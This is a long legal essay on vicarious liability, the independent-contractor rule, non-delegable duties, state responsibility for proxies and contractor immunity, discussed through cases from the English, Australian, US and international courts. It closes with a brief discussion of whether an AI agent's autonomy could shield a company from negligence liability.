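The court held the charity liable because the job had materially increased the risk of the abuse that followed. Merely putting an employee in the same building as the victim would not have been enough. The judges considered how much opportunity and power over children the work gave him, how intimate it was, and how vulnerable the children were. Whether the wrong could have furthered the employer's aims was only one factor among several. On the same day, in *Jacobi v. Griffiths*, the court ruled by four to three that a children's club was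 not liable for abuse by its programme director. His job was to organise group recreation, and he committed nearly all the assaults at his own home. The close vote suggests that the test leaves considerable room for disagreement.

American law has not settled on one approach. The Restatement favors a test based on what the employee intended, partly on the view that foreseeability would make results harder to predict. Under that test, the government would probably not have been liable in *Bushey*.

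### Employees who disobey

A clear prohibition usually does not protect an employer from liability for what her employee does. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a company gave its drivers written orders not to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver pulled across the road in front of a competitor and overturned its bus. The company had to pay because he was doing his job, which was to drive its bus and win it passengers, and the order concerned only how he did it.

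The legal scholar John Salmond stated the principle in 1907. According to the UK Supreme Court's account, he held an employer liable for wrongful acts she authorised and for a wrongful, unauthorised *mode* of doing something she authorised. She therefore remains liable if she banned only the method the employee used, but banning the whole task may put the act outside the employee's job. In *Iqbal v London Transport Executive* (1973), a bus conductor moved a bus and injured a colleague, although the employer had forbidden conductors to drive. The employer was not liable because driving was not part of a conductor's work.

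Courts sometimes have trouble deciding whether an employer has banned a task or only a way of doing it. In *Rose v Plenty* (1976), a dairy had told its milkmen not to use children as helpers or let them ride on the milk floats. One milkman paid a 13-year-old boy to help with deliveries, then injured him by driving carelessly. The dairy had to pay because two of the three appeal judges decided that the milkman was delivering milk in a forbidden way, not carrying children as a separate activity.

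An employee's disobedience is not in itself a defence, because otherwise an employer could avoid nearly all liability with a rulebook that forbade carelessness. Lord Nicholls gave a more general reason in *Dubai Aluminium v Salaam* (2002), a case about fraud by a partner in a firm. He said that businesses should expect the people who work for them to sometimes exceed their authority or defy express instructions, and that it is fair for the business to carry that risk.

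A cyclist hit by the speeding gardener can claim against the landowner, even if the cyclist knew she had told him not to speed. A tractor dealer who knows of the gardener's spending limit cannot claim against her for a sale above it, because the dealer could have refused the sale, whereas the cyclist had no choice about being hit.

If the landowner tells the gardener never to fell a tree towards the house next door, and he does so because it is quicker, she pays for the damage. If she hired him only to mow and told him to leave the trees alone, she has a much better defence. A robot that fells the beech in a forbidden direction is like the gardener who did the right job in the wrong way. That similarity is a reason not to treat her instruction as a complete defence, though vicarious liability does not cover robots.

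### The close-connection test and the Morrisons data leak

Salmond's formula is hard to apply to deliberate wrongs. In *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), the warden of a school boarding house had sexually abused boys in his care, and nobody could sensibly call that an improper mode of looking after them. The House of Lords held the school's owners liable by asking more broadly whether the abuse was so closely connected with the warden's employment that liability would be just. In *Dubai Aluminium*, Lord Nicholls stated the *close-connection* test that English courts still use. The wrong must be so closely connected with what the employee was authorised to do that a court can fairly and properly regard it as done in the ordinary course of the job.

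In *Mohamud* (2016), the UK Supreme Court applied the test and held the supermarket chain Morrisons liable for a petrol-station attendant who abused a customer, followed him to his car, ordered him never to come back and then assaulted him. Lower courts relied on some phrases in the judgment, including a remark that the attendant's motive was irrelevant, to conclude that an employer was liable if an unbroken chain of events linked the job to the wrong. The courts examined that reading in another claim against Morrisons.

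Andrew Skelton, a senior auditor at Morrisons, resented a warning he had received for minor misconduct. In November 2013, the company gave him payroll data on about 126,000 staff to pass to its external auditors. He did so, but also copied the data to a USB stick. Two months later, at home, he put the names, addresses, bank details and salaries of nearly 99,000 colleagues on a public website, using an email account designed to frame another employee. On the day Morrisons was due to announce its financial results, he sent the file to three newspapers. A criminal court later sentenced him to eight years in prison.

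More than 9,000 current and former staff sued Morrisons. The trial judge found the company was not itself at fault in any way the claimants alleged, but held it vicariously liable. He was uneasy about the result, since Skelton had wanted to hurt Morrisons and a judgment against it would help him do so. The Court of Appeal upheld the judge's decision.

In April 2020, the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. Skelton could leak the data only because Morrisons had given it to him, but the court held that neither this opportunity nor an unbroken chain of cause and effect was enough to make Morrisons liable. Morrisons had authorised him to send the data to its auditors, and he had already done that. His motive was also highly relevant, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta rather than trying, even misguidedly, to further his employer's business.

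The judges compared him with a police officer in the British Virgin Islands who left his post, went to a bar where his partner worked and fired a police revolver in a jealous rage. The government was not liable to a bystander he injured. They contrasted both men with a managing director who, at a hotel after the staff Christmas party, hit an employee for questioning one of his decisions. His company was liable although he was off duty, because he was asserting his authority as its manager.

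On this reasoning, the petrol-station attendant's racism did not matter because he was still, however badly, ordering a customer off his employer's premises. The distinction is workable but protects victims unevenly. Morrisons would almost certainly have been liable if Skelton had carelessly emailed the same file to the wrong address, but because he leaked it on purpose, his colleagues could claim only against Skelton himself, who was in prison. They might have had a stronger case under the Canadian test, since his job gave him the data and his grudge came from workplace discipline, though the leak did not serve the company's aims.

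### Work that resembles employment

English courts also apply the doctrine to relationships "akin to employment", including those of members of a religious order who taught in a school, prisoners working in a prison kitchen and foster parents working for a local council. In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), the UK Supreme Court applied both stages to an unpaid elder, Mark Sewell, who had raped a member of his congregation, Mrs B, in 1990. She was a close friend of his and had gone to a room in his home to try to persuade him to seek help from the other elders for his depression. The trial judge had awarded her £62,000.

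Sewell's role passed stage one because the organisation had assigned him work integral to its aims, had procedures for appointing and removing elders, and gave elders a place in its hierarchy. The claim failed at stage two because he was not doing an elder's work when he attacked her, and the court thought he had mainly abused his position as her friend. The trial court had accepted that she would have ended the friendship if he had not been an elder, but this made his role only one cause of her being there.

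The decision narrowed the law in two ways. First, *BXB* requires the same close-connection test for every kind of wrong. In the Morrisons case, the court had said that judges used a "more tailored version" for sexual abuse, with emphasis on the authority an employer gives an abuser over victims. Second, *BXB* restricts arguments based on risk. As the law firm Keoghs explains in *Supreme Court allows appeal in abuse claim*, when the lower courts were deciding whether Sewell's role resembled employment, they should not have considered whether making him an elder created a risk of rape.

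Australia has refused to extend this liability beyond employment. The High Court's *Bird v DP (a pseudonym)* (2024) concerned a Catholic priest, Bryan Coffey, who abused a five-year-old boy at the boy's home in 1971. The Victorian Court of Appeal had found that the bishop's control over Coffey was at least as great as an employer's and held the diocese liable. The High Court disagreed because Coffey was not an employee. Five judges said that extending liability to relationships that resemble employment would make the law uncertain and that any extension was a matter for parliaments, and a sixth judge also rejected one. The seventh, Justice Gleeson, would have extended the doctrine to priests but still found no liability, because she thought Coffey had exploited his role opportunistically and had not committed the assaults in the course of it.

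*Vicarious Liability Hits a Dead End Down Under* (2025), a casenote on Oxford Law Blogs, calls the outcome arbitrary because two nearly identical relationships can lead to opposite results if only one includes a contract of employment. It also disputes the charge of uncertainty, arguing that English judges compare the details of a role with those of an ordinary job rather than simply deciding what would be fair. This is a good reply on stage one but a weaker one on the doctrine as a whole, as the reversals in *Morrisons* and *BXB* suggest.

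Fifteen months later the High Court gave abused children another way to hold institutions liable. The claimant in *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026) had accepted that *Bird* ruled out vicarious liability for abuse by a priest, according to Meridian Lawyers' *Institution liability expanded*. He argued instead that the diocese had broken a non-delegable duty of its own, and he won. Law and Religion Australia's *Strict liability for abuse committed by non-employees* (2026) describes this as a duty to ensure that nobody entrusted with a child's care commits abuse. The court had to overrule *Lepore* (2003) to reach that result. The duty applies only where an institution has taken on a child's care, so it does not help an adult injured by a careless volunteer.

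Some parliaments have also reversed *Bird* for child abuse claims. The Australian Capital Territory did so in 2025 and Victoria in February 2026. Victoria's law also covers past abuse, according to the Parliament of Victoria's *Law change for victim-survivors of institutional child abuse* (2026). Queensland's parliament voted down a similar bill on 17 November 2026. The state's attorney-general argued that an undefined "akin to employment" test would create uncertainty and prolong litigation, according to *Can a church be held liable for abuse* (2026) by the National Secular Lobby, a campaign group.

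### Why a careful employer should pay

Sir John Holt, England's chief justice around 1700, thought it fairer that the employer should suffer for the wrong than the person who was wronged. This needs an argument, because a careful employer may be as innocent as the victim. Lord Pearce, one of the judges in the Shatwell case, doubted that there was a clear principle. He wrote that the doctrine had grown from "social convenience and rough justice", a description that the Quarterly Medical Law Review's *The Supreme Court Examine Vicarious Liability for Rape* (2023) finds still apt. Its defenders mostly appeal to the employer's control, her benefit from the work, the risks she creates or her ability to pay. (Economists add that liability gives employers a reason to prevent harm.)

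Control does not explain why employers are liable for their employees' wrongs, although an employer who can tell a worker what to do should arguably answer for how he does it. An employer is liable even if she proves that she used her control well. A hospital must pay for a surgeon's careless cut even though no manager could have directed the surgery. In *Bird*, the bishop had an employer's degree of control, yet the diocese was not vicariously liable.

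The argument from benefit holds that whoever takes the profits of an activity should also bear its losses. But the charity in *Bazley* made no profit, and the abuse defeated its purpose, yet the court refused its request for an exemption as a non-profit body. The argument would also make a landowner liable for a contractor's mistakes, since she gains as much from a tree felled by a contractor as from one felled by her gardener. The law normally makes her pay only for the gardener's mistakes.

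Risk creation explains the cases better. It accounts for the drunken seaman and the children's home, and for why an employer does not pay for everything her staff do in their free time. The Morrisons case is harder to explain, because any company that hands its payroll to one employee creates a risk that he will leak it, and he did. Disciplining staff is an ordinary part of running a supermarket, and so is the resentment it sometimes causes, which weakens the reply that revenge against an employer is too personal to count as a risk of the business.

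The UK Supreme Court said in *BXB* that an organisation's greater ability to pay does not justify extending liability beyond its principled limits. The rule also ignores wealth in ordinary cases, so a landowner of modest means must compensate a rich neighbour for an employee's wrong. The law has even let employers recover the cost from the worker. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver carelessly reversed into his own father, who worked for the same firm. The firm's insurer compensated the father, then sued the son in the firm's name and recovered the money. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless the worker had colluded or acted wilfully.

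The casenote on Oxford Law Blogs accepts that no single justification is enough but argues that several together can support the doctrine. This fits the ordinary case well, since most employers direct the work, gain from it, create its risks and can insure against them. It is harder to apply when only some of these features are present, as with the priest and the vengeful auditor, because there is no agreement on how much weight each should have. The majority in *Bird* treated that lack of agreement as a reason to limit the doctrine to employment. English judges extend it further, but not to independent contractors, even those whose work is just as dangerous as an employee's.

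## When hiring a contractor shifts liability, and when it does not

In *Quarman v Burnett* (1840), two elderly ladies owned a carriage and hired the horses and driver from a stable. They always had the same driver and had bought him a coat and hat. One day he went into their house to leave the hat, and the unattended horses bolted and injured someone. Baron Parke held that the ladies were not liable because the driver was the stable's servant, not theirs.

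Courts still hold that a principal is not vicariously liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor or the contractor's staff. In the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), Lord Sumption said that, in principle, people are liable only for their own breaches of duty. He called vicarious liability the one true exception, and said it has never covered genuine contractors.

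A better reason for the rule than the principal's lack of control is that the contractor has a business of its own. A tree-felling firm works for many customers, trains its crew, and can insure against accidents and include the premium in its price. The risk of an accident therefore belongs more to the firm than to a household that needs a tree felled once in twenty years. A neighbour who suffers damage can also still sue the firm. Lawyers often rely on lack of control because a landowner who hires the firm does not choose its crew, its saws or the direction of the cut, but employers are liable even for skilled staff they cannot direct.

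### Contractor or employee

No single fact makes someone a contractor. The American Law Institute's earlier Restatement of agency law, from 1958, lists ten factors, and English judges consider much the same ones. They include how closely the principal may direct the details of the work, whether the worker has a distinct trade, how much skill the work needs, who supplies the tools and workplace, how long the relationship lasts, whether the pay is by the hour or by the job, and whether the work is part of the principal's regular business. A gardener who comes every week, uses the landowner's mower and earns a wage looks like an employee. The felling firm looks more like a contractor, since it brings its own equipment for one day at a fixed price and loses money if the job takes two.

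The UK Supreme Court considered a harder case in *Barclays Bank plc v Various Claimants* (2020). Barclays required job applicants to pass a medical examination, and between 1968 and about 1984 it sent many of them to Dr Gordon Bates, a self-employed doctor. He examined them at his home, and 126 later alleged that he had sexually assaulted them there, according to Inner Temple Library's *Is the law of vicarious liability still ‘on the move’?* (2020). The claimants sued the bank because Bates had died in 2009 and his executors had already distributed his estate, the law firm Lewis Silkin reports.

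Two lower courts held Barclays liable. They thought the examinations benefited the bank and were part of its recruitment, and that the bank had created the risk by choosing the doctor, Bates, and sending young applicants to him. The bank had also written the questions on his form. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. Lady Hale asked whether Bates was in business on his own account or in a relationship akin to employment with the bank, and concluded that he was in business on his own account. Barclays was one of his many clients and paid him a fee for each report but no retainer. He could refuse an examination, and he presumably carried his own insurance. The bank's instructions did not make him akin to an employee, since it also told its window cleaners and auditors what it wanted from them.

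Redmond and Cross (2020), in *Vicarious Liability for the Torts of an Independent Contractor*, describe the issue as whether the contractor rule had survived the court's expansion of vicarious liability in 2016. The court held that it had, and made the law easier to predict by setting aside the argument from risk. That argument was strong here because the applicants had not chosen Bates and could not refuse to see him if they wanted the job.

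The facts of a working relationship can override the parties' agreement to call someone a contractor, as the law firm CMS notes in *Supreme Court finds employers less likely to be vicariously liable*. Companies that find work for people through an app have tested this repeatedly. In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were "workers", a category between employment and self-employment that carries a right to the minimum wage and paid holidays. Uber set the fares, dictated the contract terms and penalised drivers who declined too many trips. In 2023 the same court held that Deliveroo's riders had no employment relationship with the company for the purposes of trade union rights, mainly because they could send someone else to do the delivery.

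Neither ruling settles who must compensate a cyclist hit by an app-based driver. In *Barclays*, Lady Hale declined to tie vicarious liability to the statutory definition of a worker, though she thought the definition might help to identify people who are truly in business for themselves. A driver who cannot set his own price looks less like an independent business than Dr Bates did, but he can choose his hours and work for a rival app. California answered the question with a 2020 ballot measure, under which an app-based driver is neither an employee nor an agent of the platform, provided that the platform does not fix his hours, require him to accept particular trips or stop him working elsewhere.

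### Careless selection

A principal who hires a contractor must still choose one with reasonable care. In *Bottomley v Todmorden Cricket Club* (2003), a club hired a two-man stunt team for a pyrotechnic display at a fundraising event. The team had no liability insurance and used an untrained volunteer, who was seriously injured when the gunpowder he was loading exploded. The English Court of Appeal held the club liable because it had not taken reasonable care to find a competent and insured team for such a dangerous show.

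This liability is for the hirer's own fault, so it is only loosely an exception to the contractor rule. It also has limits. In *Naylor v Payling* (2004), a nightclub's door contractor, who had no insurance, injured a customer while throwing him out. The club's owner was not liable, because he had checked that the contractor held the local accreditation for door staff, and the court found no general duty to check a contractor's insurance.

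### Retained control

A principal who keeps control over part of the job must use that control carefully. In *Lee Lewis Construction v. Harrison* (2001), a glazing subcontractor's employee fell to his death from the tenth floor of a hospital. The main contractor had assigned its own superintendent to check that subcontractors used fall protection, and he knew the glaziers were working without independent lifelines. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the main contractor.

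A suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan led to a similar claim on a larger scale. The bomber, Ahmad Nayeb, was a Taliban operative who worked in a vehicle yard on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, an American military contractor. The Army had screened him and learned of his past involvement with the Taliban, but approved him under a programme to employ Afghans. Fluor's contract with the Army made it responsible for overseeing subcontractors' staff, and base rules required it to escort workers like Nayeb and keep them in constant view when they were away from their work sites. Fluor instead relied on a sign-out system that another Afghan employee ran.

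The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) recounts the Army's finding that Nayeb checked out tools he did not need for his job and used them to build a bomb on the base. On Veterans Day in 2016, he went undetected for nearly an hour before a soldier, Winston Hencely, confronted him near the start of a race. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17, including Hencely, who is permanently disabled. The Army mainly blamed Fluor's lack of supervision. Hencely's claim, which no court has yet tried, concerns what Fluor itself failed to do, so it does not depend on who employed Nayeb.

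This exception can discourage supervision, because a main contractor who appoints a safety inspector takes on a duty that a less conscientious one avoids by not supervising. Courts reduce the problem by requiring control over the relevant part of the work. A customer who only inspects the finished job, or can only order the crew to stop, is therefore not usually responsible for how the crew does the work.

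### Inherently dangerous work

Some work is so dangerous that the principal is liable for a contractor's carelessness even after choosing the contractor well and not interfering in the work. In *Honeywill and Stein v Larkin Brothers* (1934), a company that had installed sound equipment in a cinema hired photographers to take pictures of it. Indoor photography then required burning magnesium powder in a metal tray, and the photographers lit it too close to the curtains, which caught fire. The Court of Appeal held the sound equipment company liable to the cinema's owners because the operation was "extra-hazardous".

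English judges now regard the exception for extra-hazardous work with suspicion. In *Woodland*, Lord Sumption wrote that many of the decisions rest on arbitrary distinctions between ordinary and extraordinary hazards and may be ripe for re-examination. The Court of Appeal had already said in *Biffa Waste Services v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese* (2008) that the exception should cover only activities that are exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take. Welding near flammable material did not qualify, since a competent welder can do it safely. The flash powder probably would not qualify either.

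American courts apply a broader version. A principal can be liable if the work involves a "peculiar risk", one that he should recognise in advance as needing special precautions, even if the work is safe when done properly.

### Non-delegable duties and the swimming lesson

English judges find it easiest to defend the exception for people in the principal's care. On 5 July 2000, a ten-year-old girl went with her class to a swimming pool in Basildon for a lesson held in school hours as part of the national curriculum. The local council, which was responsible for the school, had hired Direct Swimming Services to provide the teacher and the lifeguard. The girl got into difficulties and was found hanging vertically in the water. Rescuers revived her, but she suffered a severe brain injury.

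The council was not vicariously liable for the teacher or the lifeguard, since it employed neither. The claimant argued that the council owed her a *non-delegable duty*, meaning that it could hire others to give the lesson but would remain liable if they gave it carelessly. In *Woodland*, the Supreme Court agreed that the law could impose such a duty, and Lord Sumption set out five features that normally have to be present.

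The claimant must be especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection, as patients, prisoners and children are, and as a ten-year-old girl in a swimming pool clearly is. An existing relationship must have put the claimant in the defendant's custody or care, and a court must be able to infer from it a positive duty to protect her. The girl's school had authority over her, and her parents were legally obliged to have her educated. The claimant must also have no control over how the defendant performs the duty, and neither the girl nor her parents had any say in who taught her to swim.

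The defendant must also have handed over to the contractor a function that is an integral part of the defendant's own duty, along with the custody or control that goes with it. Teaching and supervising pupils was the school's job, and the swimming teacher was doing it at the pool. Finally, the contractor must have been careless in performing that function, not in some *collateral* matter. Failing to watch a child in the water meets this condition, but the council would not have been liable if the teacher had carelessly reversed her car into a parent outside.

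The ruling established only that the council could owe the duty. The High Court found in 2015 that both the teacher and the lifeguard had been negligent, which made the council liable.

Lady Hale supported the result by imagining three girls who suffer the same accident. Amelia's parents pay for a private school, which has promised by contract to take care of her. Belinda's state school employs its own swimming teachers and is vicariously liable for them. Clara's state school hires a firm to teach swimming. Without a non-delegable duty, only Clara would have no claim against her school, and Lady Hale doubted that an ordinary person could see why.

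The limits are fairly strict. A council whose duty is only to arrange transport is not liable for a taxi firm's careless driver, and a school is not liable for the staff of a zoo that pupils visit with their own teacher. A hospital was not liable for an outside laboratory that tested a tissue sample, because the hospital was not treating the patient. The applicants in *Barclays* had a similar difficulty because, although many were young and the bank had sent them to Bates, it had not taken them into its care as a school or hospital does.

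### The neighbour's claim over the beech

Most of these exceptions would not help the neighbour whose house the felling firm crushed. A landowner who picked a reputable firm and went out for the day chose carefully and retained no control, and the neighbour is not in her care. A competent crew can fell trees safely, so after *Biffa* an English court would probably not treat the work as extra-hazardous, even though it is dangerous.

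In *Salsbury v Woodland* (1970), a householder hired a contractor to remove a large hawthorn from his front garden. The contractor did it badly, and the falling tree brought telephone wires down across the road. A neighbour who went to clear them was badly injured when he threw himself out of the way of a speeding car. The Court of Appeal held that the householder was not liable, because the job carried no special danger if the contractor did it with ordinary care.

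But the claimant in that case was hurt in the street. The owner of the crushed house can rely on older decisions about neighbouring land. In *Hughes v Percival* (1883), a man had his house rebuilt, and his builder carelessly cut into the wall it shared with the house next door. Both houses partly collapsed. Lord Blackburn held that the man had a duty to see that anyone working on the shared wall used reasonable care and skill, and could not get rid of that duty by hiring a builder. Lord Sumption explained in *Woodland* that such duties are personal because they arise from occupying the land where the hazard began.

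The neighbour's best argument is that the landowner ordered an operation on her own land that would obviously endanger the house next door if the crew did it badly. The landowner's lawyers would reply that the older cases concern shared walls, the support that one plot gives another, and dangerous things escaping from land, and that a single careless cut by a competent firm is none of these. I doubt every English judge would agree on the answer. An American court using the peculiar-risk test would more readily hold her liable, because the need for ropes and a planned line of fall is obvious before cutting starts.

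If she has to pay, she can recover the money from the firm, provided it is solvent. Lord Blackburn pointed out that an owner may also bargain for an indemnity in advance. But that agreement does not bind the neighbour, who can still sue her.

### When a private group acts for a state

Governments also act through outsiders, such as prison companies and foreign militias. A state that injures another state or its people may have to make reparation under international law, but only for conduct that the law attributes to it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its *Articles on Responsibility of States* (2001), which courts widely treat as stating existing law.

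The acts of soldiers, police and other state organs are clearly attributable to the state, including a soldier's deployment of an autonomous weapon. Article 5 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility extends attribution to private persons or companies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, as long as they are acting in that capacity. The Commission gives the example of a private security firm that a government hires to guard prisoners. If its guards beat a prisoner, the beating is an act of the state, and under Article 7 it remains one even if the government had forbidden beatings. A firm that only cleans the prison's windows exercises no governmental authority, so Article 5 does not cover its acts. States therefore have less room than private principals to avoid responsibility by outsourcing when the work involves governmental authority.

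Article 8 covers groups with no official status. Their conduct counts as the state's if they carry it out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. International courts have disagreed about how much control this requires.

The International Court of Justice took the stricter view in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained, armed and organised the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government, and some contras had killed and kidnapped civilians. The court held that the United States was not responsible for those acts merely because it had supported the contras, even if it had played a decisive part in choosing their targets and planning their operations. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had *effective control* of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. The court still held the United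 States responsible for its own acts, including arming the rebels and having agents mine Nicaraguan harbours.

The appeals judges of the UN's Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal rejected that test in *Tadić* (1999). They had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of Belgrade, because some of the charges applied only to an international conflict. For an organised armed group, they required only *overall control*. The state must help to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military activity, as well as finance or equip it, but it need not have ordered any particular act. For lone individuals and loose groups, the judges still required specific instructions.

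Suppose a government pays and arms a militia across the border, and its officers help the commanders plan an offensive. Nobody mentions prisoners. The militia then captures a village and shoots forty prisoners there. Under the overall control test, the killings are the government's act because it helped run the militia's campaign. The effective control test makes them the government's act only if someone can show that its officers directed or controlled the operation in that village. By the same reasoning, the overall control test, which comes from *Tadić*, would very probably have made the United States responsible for the contras' abuses.

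Overall control works somewhat like vicarious liability, since a state with a close enough relationship to a group is responsible even for acts it never ordered. Under the effective control test, the state's control must extend to the particular wrong. The International Court of Justice kept to effective control, its own test, in the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), holding that overall control might be suitable for classifying a conflict but stretched state responsibility too far. It did not attribute the massacre at Srebrenica to Serbia, although it found Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide and to punish those who committed it. Effective control therefore governs disputes between states. Its weakness is that a government can avoid attribution by supplying weapons and plans while taking care not to ask about the details.

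### Contractors who say they followed orders

Attributing an act to a state does not determine whom a victim can sue in a national court. The state often has immunity there, and its contractor may argue that it only did what the government wanted.

In the United States, that defence comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). The federal government hired a company to build dikes that would redirect the Missouri River. The company built them where the contract specified, and, as everyone expected, the river washed away almost 100 acres of the Yearsleys' farm. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable, because the government had validly authorised the work and the company had stayed within that authority. The owners could seek compensation from the government for the taking of their land.

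Contractors have long called this protection "derivative sovereign immunity". The Supreme Court examined that description in *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided on 25 February 2026. GEO runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado. According to the opinion (reproduced by FindLaw), detainees had to clean the common areas without pay and faced up to 72 hours in solitary confinement if they refused. A separate programme paid them a dollar a day for work such as cooking and laundry. Former detainees sued over forced labour and unjust enrichment. GEO relied on its government contract, but the trial judge found that the contract required neither policy and that GEO had developed both itself.

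GEO wanted to appeal before trial, which federal courts allow for some immunities. All nine justices agreed that it could not. Justice Elena Kagan explained that *Yearsley* protects a contractor only if it acted lawfully and within a valid authorisation, so it is a defence to liability, not a right to avoid trial. The government's own immunity does not pass to its contractors. GEO can raise *Yearsley* again on appeal if it loses.

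Two months later, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Hencely's suit against Fluor over the Bagram bombing to proceed. A lower court had blocked it, holding that in wartime, federal law displaces state-law claims against contractors working under military command, even if they disobeyed the military's instructions. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning by six votes to three and sent the case back.

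Justice Clarence Thomas compared Fluor's case with *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which a Marine pilot drowned after his helicopter crashed. His father said the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required it to open outwards. The manufacturer could not satisfy both the contract and the father's demand. *Boyle* protects a supplier in that position if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them and the supplier had warned of the dangers it knew about. Fluor faced no such conflict, because the Army had told it to supervise Nayeb carefully.

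Under these decisions, the more a contractor decided for itself, the harder it is for the contractor to blame the government. A private customer can escape liability because the contractor chose how to do the job, and for the same reason a government contractor cannot use the government's role as a defence for its own choices. When a contractor faithfully carries out a bad government order, the victim may recover from neither, because the contractor has a defence and the government may have immunity.

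### Al Shimari v. CACI

The best-known test of the defence, *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology*, took 18 years. In 2003 the US Army did not have enough interrogators at Abu Ghraib, a prison in occupied Iraq, so the government hired some from CACI, a Virginia company. The contract documents placed them under military command. But according to the 2026 decision of the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, there was a "command vacuum" in which the military supervised the interrogators inadequately and the interrogators directed military police. The court found that CACI interrogators told the police to abuse detainees before questioning. CACI's headquarters received reports of abuse in October 2003 and did nothing to stop it.

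Suhail Al Shimari, Salah Al-Ejaili and Asa'ad Al-Zuba'e, who had endured sexual assault, forced nudity, dog attacks and stress positions, sued in 2008. They alleged that CACI's interrogators had conspired with military police to "soften up" prisoners, not that its staff had physically abused them. The first jury could not agree on a verdict in April 2024. In November, a second jury awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, for a total of $42 million. CACI responded that it had been wrongly associated for almost two decades with the reckless acts of a group of military police (Fortune, 2024).

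On 12 March 2026, the appeals court upheld the verdict by two votes to one. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* explains that CACI's plea of following orders failed because the company never argued that the government had authorised the specific acts at issue, and without that it could not share in any immunity. CACI also claimed that its interrogators were *borrowed servants*, meaning that the Army had taken such complete control of them that it had become their employer for this purpose. The majority found enough evidence that CACI had kept the power to control them.

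The verdict was overturned for a different reason. The men had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in American courts for violations of international law. In June 2026, in *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, the Supreme Court held that courts may not create new claims under the statute. At most, claims survive for three wrongs that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors. The plaintiffs had argued that CACI's conduct corresponded to piracy, but on 28 August the Fourth Circuit withdrew its earlier opinion and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) calls the outcome unsurprising but sad.

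On 30 November, the three men asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026), a statement by their lawyers. The March ruling on immunity is no longer binding, but its reasoning is consistent with both *GEO* and *Hencely*, and the August opinion did not question it. CACI has avoided paying because the men lost their right to sue, not because any court accepted that it was following orders.

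### Whether the rule rewards outsourcing

One objection to the contractor rule is that it lets a company benefit from dangerous work while avoiding liability for it. A supermarket that employs its delivery drivers pays for their accidents, but it normally does not if it hires a small haulage firm to make the same deliveries. An injured pedestrian may then have a claim only against a firm with one lorry and no insurance.

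In 1956 the English legal scholar Glanville Williams argued that liability should rest on the person at fault, and that contractors were often far richer than the people who hired them. He doubted that the occasional bankrupt contractor justified complicated exceptions to the rule that hirers are not liable for a contractor's negligence. Lady Hale replied in *Woodland* that his argument hardly applies now that large organisations outsource to much poorer contractors with too little insurance or none. She and Lord Sumption also pointed out that public bodies used to do most of this work through their own staff and were liable for them. Holding a school liable for its swimming contractor therefore largely restores the liability it had before outsourcing.

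Defenders of the rule can answer that the customer still bears the cost of accidents through the price, because a contractor who expects to pay for them will charge more. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were likely to reconsider their pricing after *Hencely*, as this argument predicts. The New Law Journal, reporting on *Barclays*, noted that insurers can now expect independent contractors to carry their own cover. But the argument depends on contractors being able to pay, and a firm with too few assets to pay for accidents can undercut careful rivals because its prices don't have to cover that cost.

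Courts can also hold the principal liable despite the arrangement if the supposed contractor is really an employee, or if the principal chose the contractor carelessly, kept control of the work, or had a non-delegable duty. These rules protect schoolchildren and patients fairly well. They protect pedestrians less, because a pedestrian is in nobody's care, and a well-advised company can avoid the retained-control exception by supervising less.

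Making every principal liable for every contractor would go too far the other way, because a pensioner who hires a plumber would have to insure against the plumber's driving. A narrower reform would make businesses, but not households, liable for contractors who do part of the business's regular work, or at least require businesses to check that those contractors have insurance. An insurance check might not have helped the people who sued Barclays. Lady Hale assumed that Dr Bates had insurance but noted that it might not have covered deliberate assaults.

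## Whether a machine's autonomy is a defence in a civil suit

A customer is often not liable for a contractor's accident because the contractor chose how to do the job. A company whose AI agent has done damage may similarly try to argue that it did not cause the harm, or at least was not careless, because the software picked the harmful step by itself and nobody ordered or foresaw that step.

Comparing the machine to a contractor does not help the company much, because the victim can sue a contractor but not a machine. The machine's autonomy can still help the company's defence, because anyone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the damage. Both are harder to prove when the machine did something nobody involved expected.

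### Whether the machine's choice breaks the chain

A careless defendant still escapes liability if a later event, called a *superseding cause*, breaks the link between the carelessness and the harm. Suppose the landowner carelessly stacks felled timber against the neighbour's house and a stranger sets fire to it. A court might well decide that the arsonist, not the landowner, caused the damage. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that judges tracing harm back to its source usually stop at a free, deliberate and informed human act.

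The neighbour can sue the arsonist, but if a court held only the robot responsible, he would have nobody to sue. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter urging California's governor to abolish the defence, points out that AI has no liability insurance or bank account. The letter compares the company to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who cannot shift the blame to the dog.

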